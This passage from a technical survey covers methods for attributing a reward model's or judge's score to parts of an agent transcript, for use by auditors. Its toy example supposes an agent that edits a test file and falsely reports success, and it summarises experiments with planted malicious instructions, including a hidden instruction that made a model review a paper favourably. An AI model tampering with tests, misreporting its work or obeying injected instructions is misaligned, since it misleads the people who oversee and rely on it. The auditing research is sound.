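Another approach is to score random subsets of the turns and fit a linear formula to the results, with one coefficient per turn. This is the idea behind LIME, a general method for explaining models. Fitting all 16 subsets of the four-turn run with equal weight gives coefficients of 1, 0, 2.5 and 2.5, the same as the Shapley values. But the formula predicts a score of 9.25 for the full transcript, which actually scores 8, because a linear formula can't represent the fact that T3 and T4 together earn no more points than either alone. Comparing the prediction with the real score is a useful check for redundancy.

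Exact values can also be computed quickly if a simpler model replaces the real one. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for question answering with a nearest-neighbor model, which predicts a word by looking up similar passages. Its structure allows an exact calculation in roughly n² steps, but the resulting values explain the nearest-neighbor model and apply to the original only as far as the two behave alike.

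### Grouping text into larger units

Explaining the score of a transcript with thousands of tokens rarely requires a separate number for each token. Cao and colleagues used single tokens as units for very short responses, grammatical phrases for medium ones and sentences for longer ones. In an agent's transcript, turns are the obvious unit, and an auditor could group them further into subtasks. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) applies the same idea to explain why an agent took a certain action. It first scores whole components of the agent's history, then the sentences within the highest-scoring ones.

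Cao and colleagues also reduced the number of scorings with Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for units that belong to groups. The calculation tries different subsets within a unit's own group, but includes or excludes every other group as a block. The number of scorings then grows with the square of the number of units instead of as 2ⁿ, though 100 turns would still take on the order of 10,000 scorings, compared with 2,020 for 20 sampled orders.

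Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, also use Owen values and state that they are provably equal to Shapley values, while Cao and colleagues call them an approximation. Extending the example shows that the two can differ. Suppose the agent repeats its report of success in a fifth turn, T5, and any one of T3, T4 and T5 is enough to earn the 5 points. The Shapley value gives each turn 1.67 points. If T4 and T5 form a group of reports and T3 stands alone, the Owen value gives T3 2.5 points and the two reports 1.25 each. The grouped result may be more useful, because repeating a claim no longer increases the claims' combined share. But it depends on how the turns are grouped, so an auditor should state the grouping along with the result.

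Both papers distribute a reward model's score over a response to train a language model, so they test whether the shares help training, not whether they are faithful. In *SCAR*, a model trained on these shares to write positive movie reviews reached an average reward of 9.27, compared with 6.86 when it received the whole reward at the end. But spreading the reward evenly over all tokens, which gives no information about the words that mattered, also raised the average, to 7.73. Koo and colleagues found that Shapley-based shares alone left the average reward on a helpfulness dataset almost unchanged, at 5.91 compared with 5.94. Combining them with LIME and tuning the weight of each raised it to 6.58. Better training is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified what moved the score.

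Some of the attributions look reasonable. In one movie review from *SCAR*, the phrase "disturbing to sit through" gets negative shares and the word "moving" gets the largest positive one. Koo and colleagues found that almost all the methods in their examples gave weight to the final token, and they suspect this is because the reward model learned to produce its score there.

### Searching for the few turns that matter

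An auditor of a long run may not need a share for every turn if a method can find the handful with the most influence. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, designed a search for this. It looks for the K passages in a long text that contributed most to a language model's answer, and it proceeds in rounds:

1. Divide the text into somewhat more than K groups of passages.
2. Calculate a contribution for each group, for example its Shapley value among the groups.
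3. Keep the K groups with the largest contributions and discard the others.
4. Split each remaining group in half and repeat until every group is a single passage.

For a run of 160 turns and K = 5, the search would start with 8 groups of 20 turns and finish after six rounds, each with at most 10 groups. With 20 sampled orders per round, this takes at most 1,280 scorings, compared with 3,220 for sampling over all 160 turns. The later rounds also take much less compute because the discarded turns are no longer in the input.

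To test the method, Wang and colleagues planted the same malicious instruction at five random places in a long document. Each copy alone could cause the wrong answer, so the copies were redundant, like T3 and T4. The answering model was Llama-3.1-8B, and each method selected the five 100-word passages it rated most influential. Precision is the proportion of these passages that contained part of a planted instruction. The figures below are for a set of documents averaging about 11,200 words.

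| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley value, 5 sampled orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| LIME, 500 subsets | 0.72 | 411 |
| One passage alone | 0.94 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |
| Shapley value, 20 sampled orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |

Leave-one-out did as badly as the toy example suggests. TracLLM was as accurate as the Shapley value with 20 orders and took about a fifth of the time. The gap grew with length, and at 40,000 words the Shapley calculation took 18 times as long. In a related test with three copies of the instruction, removing the five passages TracLLM identified reduced the attack's success rate from 77 to 3 percent, which confirms that those passages caused the answer.

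Testing each passage alone was a hundred times faster here and just as accurate, because every planted instruction was sufficient on its own. When Wang and colleagues split the attack into two passages that worked only together, testing passages alone found 14 percent of them and TracLLM found 95 percent. An auditor rarely knows in advance which situation applies, but testing passages alone is fast enough to be worth doing first.

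TracLLM averages only the largest 20 percent of the contributions it observes for each group, on the grounds that a passage often shows its effect only alongside certain others, and then takes the highest result from several methods. This accounts for some of its accuracy, but the results need not add up to a total. In the four-turn run, T3 and T4 would get 5 points each. The search also favors passages that raise the value it measures. If it measured a judge's score, it would tend to discard turns that lowered the score, so an auditor looking for those turns would have to run it again with the sign reversed.

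Wang and colleagues prove that the search with exact Shapley values finds all the responsible passages in two cases, when any one of them is enough to produce the answer and when all of them are needed, provided K is at least the number of responsible passages. A judge that adds up points for different qualities fits neither case, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Removing parts of the judgment

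Some judges answer a checklist instead of giving a single overall score, which allows a calculation that takes much less computation. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) considers checklists in which the output must pass every check, and divides responsibility for the verdict among the checks. Because the judge has already answered each check separately, one can work out the verdict for any shorter checklist without asking the judge again. If an output fails four checks, any one of them would have been enough to reject it, so each gets a quarter of the responsibility. This identifies the decisive checks exactly, but not the turns that led the judge to answer them as it did. To find those turns, an auditor could apply leave-one-out to the few checks that mattered.

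*MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources behind a search engine's answer, avoids repeated scoring for a different reason. In its tests, a language model judging altered answers gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two that meant the same to a human reader. The method therefore breaks the answer into key points, has a model judge how well each source supports each point, and calculates the Shapley values from those judgments. The equivalent for a transcript would be to judge how well each turn supports each reason behind a verdict. The result would be steadier, but it would explain a score rebuilt from those judgments, which might not match the judge's original score.

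### What breaks when a turn disappears

The turns of a transcript depend on one another more than the passages of a document do. If an auditor deletes the turn in which an agent created a file, a later turn opens a file that was never created. If the auditor deletes a command but leaves its output, the transcript shows a result with no command to produce it. The change in score then includes the effect of the inconsistency on the reward model as well as the effect of losing the deleted text.

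In the four-turn run, suppose that the test output in T3 lists the test file as modified, and that a different judge deducts 3 points when an output mentions a change that no turn made. The real transcript contains the edit, so this judge also gives it 8 points. The attributions nevertheless change:

| Calculation | Judge | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
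| Leave-one-out | Deducts for contradictions | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Original | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value | Deducts for contradictions | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Leave-one-out now makes T2 seem the most valuable turn, although T2 only prevents a contradiction that deleting it would create. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the calculation includes transcripts that could never occur, and the judge behaves differently on them.

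Here the artifact happens to point the auditor toward the hack, but it would also point to any harmless edit that a later output mentions. Deleting a command together with its output, or deleting a whole subtask, removes some contradictions, but not those with later turns that rely on the deleted work.

Reward models have a further problem with partial text, because they normally learn from complete responses. In a worked example, Koo and colleagues calculate shares for the sentence "I like apples" by replacing missing words with a placeholder, so one input is the word "like" between two placeholders. The example's rewards are invented. A real reward model would also return a number for such an input, but its training would not have given that number a clear meaning. Cao and colleagues, who filled the gaps with blank spaces, list as a limitation their assumption that a reward model can meaningfully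 score partial text. They add that this assumption may not suit scorers that check only a final answer.

The more a method does to handle redundancy, the more it relies on this assumption. Leave-one-out removes only one turn at a time. Sampled Shapley uses partial transcripts of every size, which on average contain half the turns. By the last rounds of a TracLLM search over a 160-turn run, the scorer would receive 10 turns or fewer. Wang and colleagues could accept this because a question about a document still makes sense when most of the document is missing, but a judge of an agent's work would be assessing a run with most of the work removed.

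Deleting a turn also shortens the transcript and shifts the later turns. Replacing it with neutral text of the same length would prevent that, though a block of blanks or placeholders is itself unusual. Cao and colleagues note that the ideal would be to have the language model write new text for the missing parts and average the resulting rewards. For an agent, that would mean re-running it from the deleted turn.

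### Replacing a turn with a plausible alternative

Rewriting a turn avoids the hole. It also makes the comparison explicit, since someone has to choose what the turn should say instead.

In the four-turn run, an auditor could replace the test edit in T2 with a genuine repair, and the toy judge's score would stay at 8. The later turns would still make sense as long as the outputs did not mention the edited file. T2 would get a zero, as it does with leave-one-out, but this zero is more informative because it shows that the judge does not distinguish the hack from honest work. However, the auditor would have to suspect T2 already to try the replacement.

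Other turns are harder to rewrite alone. If the auditor changes the results in T3 from passing to failing, the report in T4 becomes a lie, and that may affect the judge's score. Changing both turns so that the agent honestly reports failure gives a coherent transcript with a score of 3. The 5-point drop is then the combined effect of both changes, and the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

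Researchers have used rewriting mainly to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) avoid random changes to characters or words because they want the rewritten text to be grammatical and meaningful. For each of 15 attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness and verbosity, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and then rewrites the text around them, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. If the reward model's preference flips, that attribute mattered to the decision; otherwise, the preference was robust to that change.

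One result supports the approach. Of three reward models, only one had been trained on a dataset about harmful requests. On that dataset, its preferences flipped most often when the preferred response was rewritten to be more harmful. The rewrites also exposed strange behavior in the same model, which in one example gave a refusal a higher reward after GPT-4o had added disrespectful language to it.

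A rewrite usually changes more than intended. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors while changing something else, such as the sentiment of a review. Suppose a positive review with typos scores 5, positive sentiment adds 2 points, and correcting the typos adds 1. Rewriting the review as negative gives 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, so sentiment appears to add only 1 point. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the text a second time, back to positive. This version scores 6, and comparing it with the first rewrite gives the correct difference of 2, because neither has typos.

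The correction works on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Because it estimates an average over many responses, it can reveal a reward model's general tendencies but can't reliably explain one score. An auditor could apply the idea to a transcript by comparing a turn with a claim removed to the same turn with the claim written back in, though Reber and colleagues did not test this.

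### Checking an explanation in both directions

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose the explanations. It reads a prompt and two responses and describes behaviors that may have earned one response the higher reward, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." Another language model then adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes the strictest test if adding the behavior raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. The explainer was trained on both passing and failing explanations, so it learned from how the reward model actually scored the edits.

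The test used 300 new pairs of responses, with three explanations for each pair. On the reward model FsfairX, 48.4 percent of the explainer's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35.6 percent of GPT-4o's and 21.1 percent for the method of Jiang and colleagues. On two other reward models, the best versions of the explainer reached 41.4 and 45.3 percent, while GPT-4o reached 35.0 and 38.1 percent.

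For a rough comparison, if every edit moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests. The trained explainer does much better, but more than half of its explanations still fail. The test also measures only the direction of the change, so an explanation can pass even if the behavior accounts for a tiny part of the difference between the two rewards.

A language model given only an explanation and the two responses identified the higher-scoring response 91.6 percent of the time on FsfairX. An explanation can therefore describe a real difference between two responses, and even predict which scores higher, without identifying anything that affected the reward, which is why such tests are necessary.

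The edits themselves need checking because they can change more than the attribute being tested. Two language models rated the edits' quality above 9 out of 10 on average, but one published example has this problem. To test whether answering directly raises the reward, the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer to the question "Why can cattle fly?" The reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but the addition also made the answer more clearly correct, so the test can't separate the effect of directness from that of correctness.

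He and colleagues also used the explanations to look for superficial features that reward models favor, then retrained the models to ignore them. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2 percent, so the explanations account for about 2.5 points of the improvement.

### Alternative runs that could have happened

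*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) comes closest to rewriting part of an agent's run. The agent moves through a small grid representing a burning building, rescuing people and fighting the fire. An explanation shows a stretch of the original run, an alternative stretch from the same starting point, and the average reward for each stretch. The simulator carries out the alternative actions, which solves the problem of impossible transcripts because the result is always something that could have happened.

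A search procedure chooses alternatives by weighing six criteria, including a large difference in reward and similarity to the original. To measure how informative the explanations were, Wehner and colleagues trained a small neural network on 800 of them and had it predict the rewards of new stretches. Explanations from the search were more informative than randomly chosen ones. However, the network's predictions correlated with the true rewards at 0.60 at most, so it missed part of what determined the reward. The researchers did not test whether people would learn more.

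Applying the idea to a coding agent would require restoring its files and programs to an earlier state, which is not always possible. An auditor would also have to compare two whole runs, because a typical reward model gives one score to a complete transcript. The reward function in the grid scores every state and action, so its scores can be averaged over a short stretch.

### The lengths that researchers tested

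The experiments with language reward models all used single responses, and the one experiment on long documents explained a language model's answers. No study in the table measured how turns contribute to a reward model's score on a long transcript.

| Study | What it explains | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Reward model's score | Movie reviews, summaries and replies to instructions |
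| Koo and colleagues | Reward model's score | Single replies |
| Reber and colleagues | Average effect of an attribute on the reward | Single responses |
| Jiang and colleagues | Preference between two responses | Single replies, from a sentence to about 800 words |
| He and colleagues | Preference between two responses | Pairs of single responses, short in the published examples |
| Wang and colleagues | A generated answer | Documents averaging about 10,600 to 18,400 words |
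| Wehner and colleagues | Reward for a stretch of actions | Runs of up to 75 steps in a grid |

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides a benchmark with long agent runs, but its methods measure how each part of a run changed the likelihood of the agent's later behavior. Replacing that likelihood with a judge's score would be straightforward, but the benchmark's annotations would then be the wrong standard because they identify what influenced the agent rather than the judge.

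Jiang and colleagues provide the only direct indication of how well rewriting works on longer responses. On two datasets with responses of one or a few sentences, they found preference-flipping rewrites for both responses in 69 and 80 percent of cases, compared with only 33 percent on a dataset with responses of about 800 words. The rewrites also changed the meaning of the longer responses much less. Length may not fully explain the drop, because the researchers limited the long-response dataset to pairs in which human raters had scored one response higher on every criterion, and such clear preferences should be harder to reverse.

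The average transcript in *Interlock* is roughly eighty times as long as those replies, so rewriting one turn will rarely flip a preference between two runs. An auditor will usually need to measure the change in the score itself, which rules out judges that return only a preference.

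## Gradients, attention and internal features

Computing gradients, attention weights and internal features requires access to the scorer's weights, the learned numbers that define the model, whereas deleting a turn and scoring again only requires running the scorer. Developers have the weights of their own reward models, and many reward models are free to download, but a judge from a commercial provider usually returns only text. A verifier is an ordinary program, so it has no learned weights to inspect.

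The main advantage of gradients is speed. Removing each token of the average *Interlock* transcript in turn would take more than 84,000 scorings. A gradient estimates every token's effect on the score after one scoring and one backward pass, a calculation that runs through the model in reverse.

### Estimating every token's effect at once

Before its first layer, a reward model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's contribution as the drop in reward when a null token, which has no content, takes its place:

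I_i = R(E) − R(E with e_i replaced by e_∅)

Here E is the full list of embeddings, e_i is the embedding of token i, and e_∅ is that of the null token. The text keeps its length, so the later tokens stay in place. An exact calculation takes one scoring per token, so Wu and colleagues approximate it. The gradient ∇_i R contains the rate at which the reward changes with each number in e_i. If the reward followed a straight line, swapping e_i for e_∅ would change it by ∇_i R · (e_∅ − e_i). The drop is therefore roughly

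I_i ≈ ∇_i R · (e_i − e_∅)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a token's embedding has only two numbers, (2, 1), the null token's embedding is (0, 2) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3). Subtracting the null embedding from the token's gives (2, −1), so the estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.7. One backward pass produces the gradients for all tokens. An auditor could then add up the estimates within each turn, because effects add in a linear approximation.

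Real scorers are not linear. In the four-turn run, let t₃ be 0 when the test results (T3) are absent and 1 when they are fully present, with values in between for partial presence. Define t₄ the same way for the report of success (T4). A smooth version of the toy judge's rule awards 5 × (1 − (1 − t₃)(1 − t₄)) points. The slope for t₃ is 5 × (1 − t₄), which is zero when T4 is fully present. Likewise, the slope for t₄ is zero when T3 is fully present. The estimate therefore gives both turns zero, as leave-one-out does.

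The gradient can also miss effects that leave-one-out detects. Suppose a reward model gives all 5 points once t₃ reaches 0.5 and nothing more after that. Deleting T3 would lower the score by 5 points, but the gradient at full strength is zero.

### What the training results show

Wu and colleagues developed the estimate for training, in a method called P2T. A process reward model first gives each step of a mathematical solution a reward R_s. P2T then gives each token in the step

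R_s + η · w_i · R_s, where w_i = |I_i| / Σ|I_j|

The sum covers the tokens of the step, and η is normally 0.5. Every token keeps the full step reward, and the attribution only increases its size. Wu and colleagues chose this because the estimates "can be inherently noisy or imprecise", and keeping the full step reward limits the damage from a bad estimate.

The weights ignore the sign of the estimate. If a step with a reward of 1 has three tokens with influences of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, the tokens receive rewards of 1.30, 1.15 and 1.05. The second token lowered the step's reward but receives more than the third, which raised it. A signed version would give the second token 0.85, which seems more sensible, but it trained a worse model. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven mathematics benchmarks after training.

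| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer only | 48.0% |
| Also the step reward, equal for all tokens in a step | 50.6% |
| P2T, signed version | 52.6% |
| P2T, standard version | 53.8% |
| P2T, with an end-of-turn marker as the null token | 50.3% |

An auditor needs to know whether a passage raised or lowered the score, yet the version that discards this information trained better. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms in a step may be out of balance, which would affect training even if every sign were right. Training results also depend on the quality of the reward model. With a weaker one, the standard method reached only 50.0 percent. Even a perfectly faithful attribution could lead to poor training if the reward model is poor, and an unfaithful one could help if it happened to emphasize useful tokens.

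Checking the estimates against exact replacement for a sample of tokens, or training with random weights, would be more informative about faithfulness, but Wu and colleagues report neither comparison. They do show that the choice of null token matters. The standard choice is the padding token, which almost never appears inside a solution. Using an end-of-turn marker instead removes the whole benefit of distributing the reward within steps, probably because the marker signals a finished response, and the reward model assesses whether a response is finished.

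### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deal with flat slopes by measuring the slope at many points between a baseline x′ and the real input x. The points lie on a straight path, x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. The attribution to input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i f(x(α)) dα

The integral is the average slope along the path. In the smoothed four-turn run, t₃ and t₄ both equal α, so the slope for each is 5 × (1 − α), which averages 2.5. T1 gets 1 point, the test edit in T2 gets none, and T3 and T4 get 2.5 each. These equal the Shapley values, but the match depends on how the example smooths the rule. With a real reward model, the scores between the baseline and the text depend on the model itself.

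The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. At each point on the path, the change in the score is the sum of the changes due to the separate inputs, and adding these up along the whole path gives the total difference. Software can only sample the path, so completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, used 20 values of α, from 0.05 to 1. With these, T3 and T4 would get 2.375 each and the total would be 5.75 instead of 6, so an auditor would know to sample more values. But any division of 6 points adds up to 6, so completeness does not establish that the individual shares are right.

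The total also depends on the baseline. To divide the 6 points that the turns add, an auditor would have to blank out only the turns and keep the task text unchanged along the whole path. The blank could be a list of zeros, which represents no real token, or a padding token, which is real but would be very unusual when repeated thousands of times. The inputs between the blank and the real text are even more unusual, because half of a word's embedding does not correspond to any word.

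Some variants are meant to reduce these problems. Sanyal and Ren's discretized version of integrated gradients keeps the path close to the embeddings of real words. SmoothGrad doesn't use a path. It averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, which smooths out small irregularities but doesn't help where the score is flat over a wide region.

### Attribution that piles up at the beginning

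Liu and colleagues propose a simpler gradient method, which measures how far a small change to a token could move the model's final hidden state in a chosen direction. They tested it on next-word prediction. For a reward model, the natural direction would be w, the list of weights that turns the final hidden state into a score.

In one sentence, this method traced Llama-3.2 1B's prediction that a person is "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia". On the same sentence, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline assigned so much influence to the first few tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

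Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attention sink, the tendency of language models to give a few tokens, especially the first, far more attention than their content warrants. In each layer, every token distributes attention weights over itself and the earlier tokens, and the weights must sum to 1. The usual explanation is that when nothing is relevant to a token, its weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is available to every later one. Near the zero baseline, the embeddings carry almost no information, and the gradients fall off roughly exponentially from the beginning of the text. The gradients near the baseline are also large, so they dominate the average over the path.

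The first tokens in an agent's transcript are usually system instructions or task text, so integrated gradients could make the task look decisive whatever the agent did. An auditor might mistake this for a position effect in the score, when it comes from interpolated inputs on the integration path, which the reward model never had to score. Replacing the early passage and rescoring the transcript would distinguish the two explanations.

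Liu and colleagues also tested the methods beyond the "Columbia" sentence, on six models and two datasets. They removed the 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how much less likely the correct next word became. Integrated gradients did worse than multiplying each embedding by its gradient in six of the 12 model-dataset combinations, about equally well in five, and better in one. Integrated gradients also took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient.

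The result depends partly on what replaces the removed tokens. With zeros, integrated gradients scored 0.69 on one dataset for Gemma-3 1B, while the simpler method scored 1.56 (higher is better). With padding tokens, integrated gradients scored 0.81, the simpler method 0.80, and removing random tokens 0.63. For Llama-3.2 3B, the simpler method kept a clear lead with either replacement. A faithfulness test therefore also depends on the choice of baseline, and a method that does well on one model may do poorly on another.

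### Tracing an output through attention

Attention weights are an obvious place to look for what influenced an output, because they determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find the passages in a long document that caused a language model's answer. The simplest version of this method averages the weights from the answer to all the tokens in a passage, across all layers and attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within each layer). Wang and colleagues identified two weaknesses in this averaging.

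Much of a passage's attention weight falls on a few tokens, such as periods, where the model may collect information about the sentence. Averaging over the whole passage dilutes this signal, so AttnTrace uses only the five tokens with the highest weights.

The other is that passages with the same effect share the attention between them. The weight on token j is

exp(β_j) / Σ exp(β_i)

where β measures how well a token matches what the model is looking for. Suppose one relevant token contributes 20 to the sum and all the irrelevant tokens together contribute another 20. The relevant token gets half the attention. With two such tokens each gets a third, and with five each gets a sixth. Redundancy is less damaging here than in leave-one-out, but it still makes important passages harder to distinguish. AttnTrace therefore takes a random 40 percent of the passages, calculates their scores, and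 repeats this 30 times, so that competing passages appear together less often.

The table gives results for the main TracLLM test, with five copies of a malicious instruction in documents of about 11,200 words. Precision is defined as before, and recall is the share that the method found of all 100-word passages containing part of an instruction.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
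|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |

The gradient method did no better than guessing. Judging from the published figures, about six of roughly 112 passages contained part of an instruction, so random choices would have a precision of about 0.05. Wang and colleagues blame noise in the gradients. The gradients may also have been near zero because the five copies made one another redundant. P2T multiplies the gradient by a difference between embeddings, which might help somewhat, but this is still a poor result for the method that needs the least compute to explain a long input.

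### Whether attention explains anything

Liu and colleagues caution that attention-based scores do not directly measure a token's causal influence and can mislead. An attention head multiplies each token's weight by a value vector, which contains the information the head passes on, and adds the results. If the values are simplified to single numbers, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 contributes 0.40, which is five times as much with a quarter of the attention.

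Attention weights also have no sign, so a passage that lowered the score can rank as high as one that raised it. After the first layer, a token's hidden state already contains information from earlier tokens, so strong attention to the report in T4 might mostly carry information about the test results in T3.

The best evidence for AttnTrace comes from removing the passages it selected. In documents with three copies of the attack's instruction, removal cut the attack's success rate from 77 percent to 1 percent. The ranking had therefore found the passages that caused the answer, whether or not attention weights are reliable explanations in general. An auditor could test an individual transcript the same way, using attention to choose a few turns and then deleting or rewriting them to measure their effects on the score.

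A scalar reward model doesn't write an answer, so applying this to its score would mean measuring attention from the last token, where the model computes the score. A judge that writes its reasons first may attend mostly to those reasons when it gives the verdict, so an auditor would also have to trace the reasons back to the transcript.

In one example, AttnTrace came close to explaining a judgment. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to review an 18,350-word paper that contained a hidden instruction to review it favorably, and the model recommended acceptance. AttnTrace ranked the passage with the instruction first. Because GPT-4o-mini's weights are not public, AttnTrace ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same text instead. This substitution probably works here because a direct command influences most models in similar ways. A judge's milder preferences may be particular to that judge, in which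 case another model's attention could not reliably reveal them.

### Features as reasons for a score

Gradients and attention point to a place in the text without giving a reason. Sparse autoencoders can suggest reasons. Individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a second, smaller network to rewrite the hidden state x as a much longer list z in which few entries are active:

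z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are learned tables of weights, b is a learned list of constants, and TopK sets all but the K largest entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is a feature. To label a feature, researchers collect passages that activate it strongly and usually ask a language model what the passages have in common.

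Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such features into the scorer. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model's layers, converts the hidden state at the last token into features, and computes the reward as

r = Σ w_i z_i

This breaks the score down exactly, giving each feature a share of w_i z_i. The largest version has 65,536 features, and at most 192 can be active at once. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for Skywork, a well-known conventional reward model. When the learned features were replaced with random ones, the benchmark score fell to 68.4. An interpretable scorer can therefore be as accurate as an ordinary one, at least on single replies.

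The feature labels are less exact than the arithmetic. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as concerning ethical considerations, but one of the feature's three published example passages is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may partly reward a polite ending.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied reward models that they had trained on preferences about safety. They recorded features at the end of each sentence and compared the total activation of each feature in the preferred responses, h⁺, with its total in the rejected ones, h⁻:

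s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the highest rating. In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave identical ratings to more than 80 percent.

Agreement on a feature's label does not show that the feature affects the reward. The top-ranked feature has a value of 0.59, and GPT-4o described it as detecting content that engages in or promotes harm. Taken literally, a positive value means that the feature was more active in the preferred responses, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Shi and colleagues tested the features by using them to choose training examples. When they reversed the preference in a small number of strongly safety-related pairs, the new reward models did much worse on safety but almost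 as well on ordinary chat. This shows that the features can be used to find influential training data, which is weaker evidence about what affected the original model's score on a given response.

### Switching a feature off

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how features affect the reward. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one with Markdown formatting such as bold type and lists and one in plain text. They then selected ten features that were consistently more active in the formatted versions, set them to zero inside the reward model, and rescored the test responses.

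The accuracy of six reward models rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where a well-formatted wrong answer is paired with a plain correct one. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy part, where the correct answer has the better formatting, and by only 1.0 point when both answers had the same formatting. This is what one would expect if the features encoded a preference for formatting. They did not encode all of that preference, since one model, Tulu, still chose the wrong answer in more than half of the hard cases.

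The same feature can matter differently in different reward models. When Sun and colleagues applied the features they found in Skywork to Tulu, its accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent on the hard part but fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent on the easy part. An auditor should therefore repeat the test on the reward model that produced the score.

The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction also complicates measurement. Passing hidden states through it without switching off any features changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the first ten layers, and the effect became erratic in later ones. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the underlying language model, which probably differs most from the reward model in those later layers. To explain a single score, one would have to compare the rewards computed from the reconstruction with the feature on and off, because comparing with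 the original score would mix the feature's effect with the reconstruction error.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Another weakness of choosing features by comparing high-scoring with low-scoring text is that the two groups may differ in more than quality. For *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. They trained an autoencoder on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, as it processed these solutions, and looked for features of good reasoning.

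The selected features scored 0.79 on a scale where 0 means two groups overlap and 1 means they separate perfectly, but the researchers had chosen those features because they separated these same solutions. All 16,384 features together scored 0.005. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all.

Much of the difference between the high-reward and low-reward solutions was whether they were complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 percent of the high-reward solutions and 69 percent of the others. A classifier that used only the length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section had been closed ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That estimate is imprecise, and the results come from single runs, but they still cast doubt on the label "good reasoning".

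Similar doubts apply to features inside reward models. Zhang and colleagues labeled one positively weighted SARM feature as concerning calculations and programming, but two of its three published examples contain a boxed final answer, so the feature may be detecting that format. Features could be mislabeled in the same way on agents' transcripts, because successful runs tend to end with a report and failed ones may simply stop. A feature labeled "careful work" could actually detect reports of success, like the false one in T4. Comparing only finished runs of similar length would remove the most obvious confound.

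### From a feature back to a turn

A feature can suggest why a passage affected the score, but the published methods mostly don't preserve the passage's location. SARM computes its features at the last token, after the model has combined information from the whole text. Sun and colleagues average each feature over all tokens when selecting features, and Shi and colleagues add up activations over sentences. Keeping the sentence values separate would show where a feature was active. But a feature can be active in a turn without affecting the final score, because the later layers may not use it.

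Combining features with deletion would address this. In a model like SARM, the change in the score after removing a turn is exactly

Σ w_i × (change in z_i)

Suppose that deleting T3 from the four-turn run lowers the score by 4 points. The breakdown might show that 3 points were lost because a "passing tests" feature disappeared and 1 because a negatively weighted "unsupported claim" feature activated, since T4 now reports a success that nothing in the transcript supports. The auditor could then attribute 3 points to the test results and treat the other point as a side effect of the deletion. This attribution would be only as reliable as the feature labels, and none of the three papers on reward-model features includes such an analysis.

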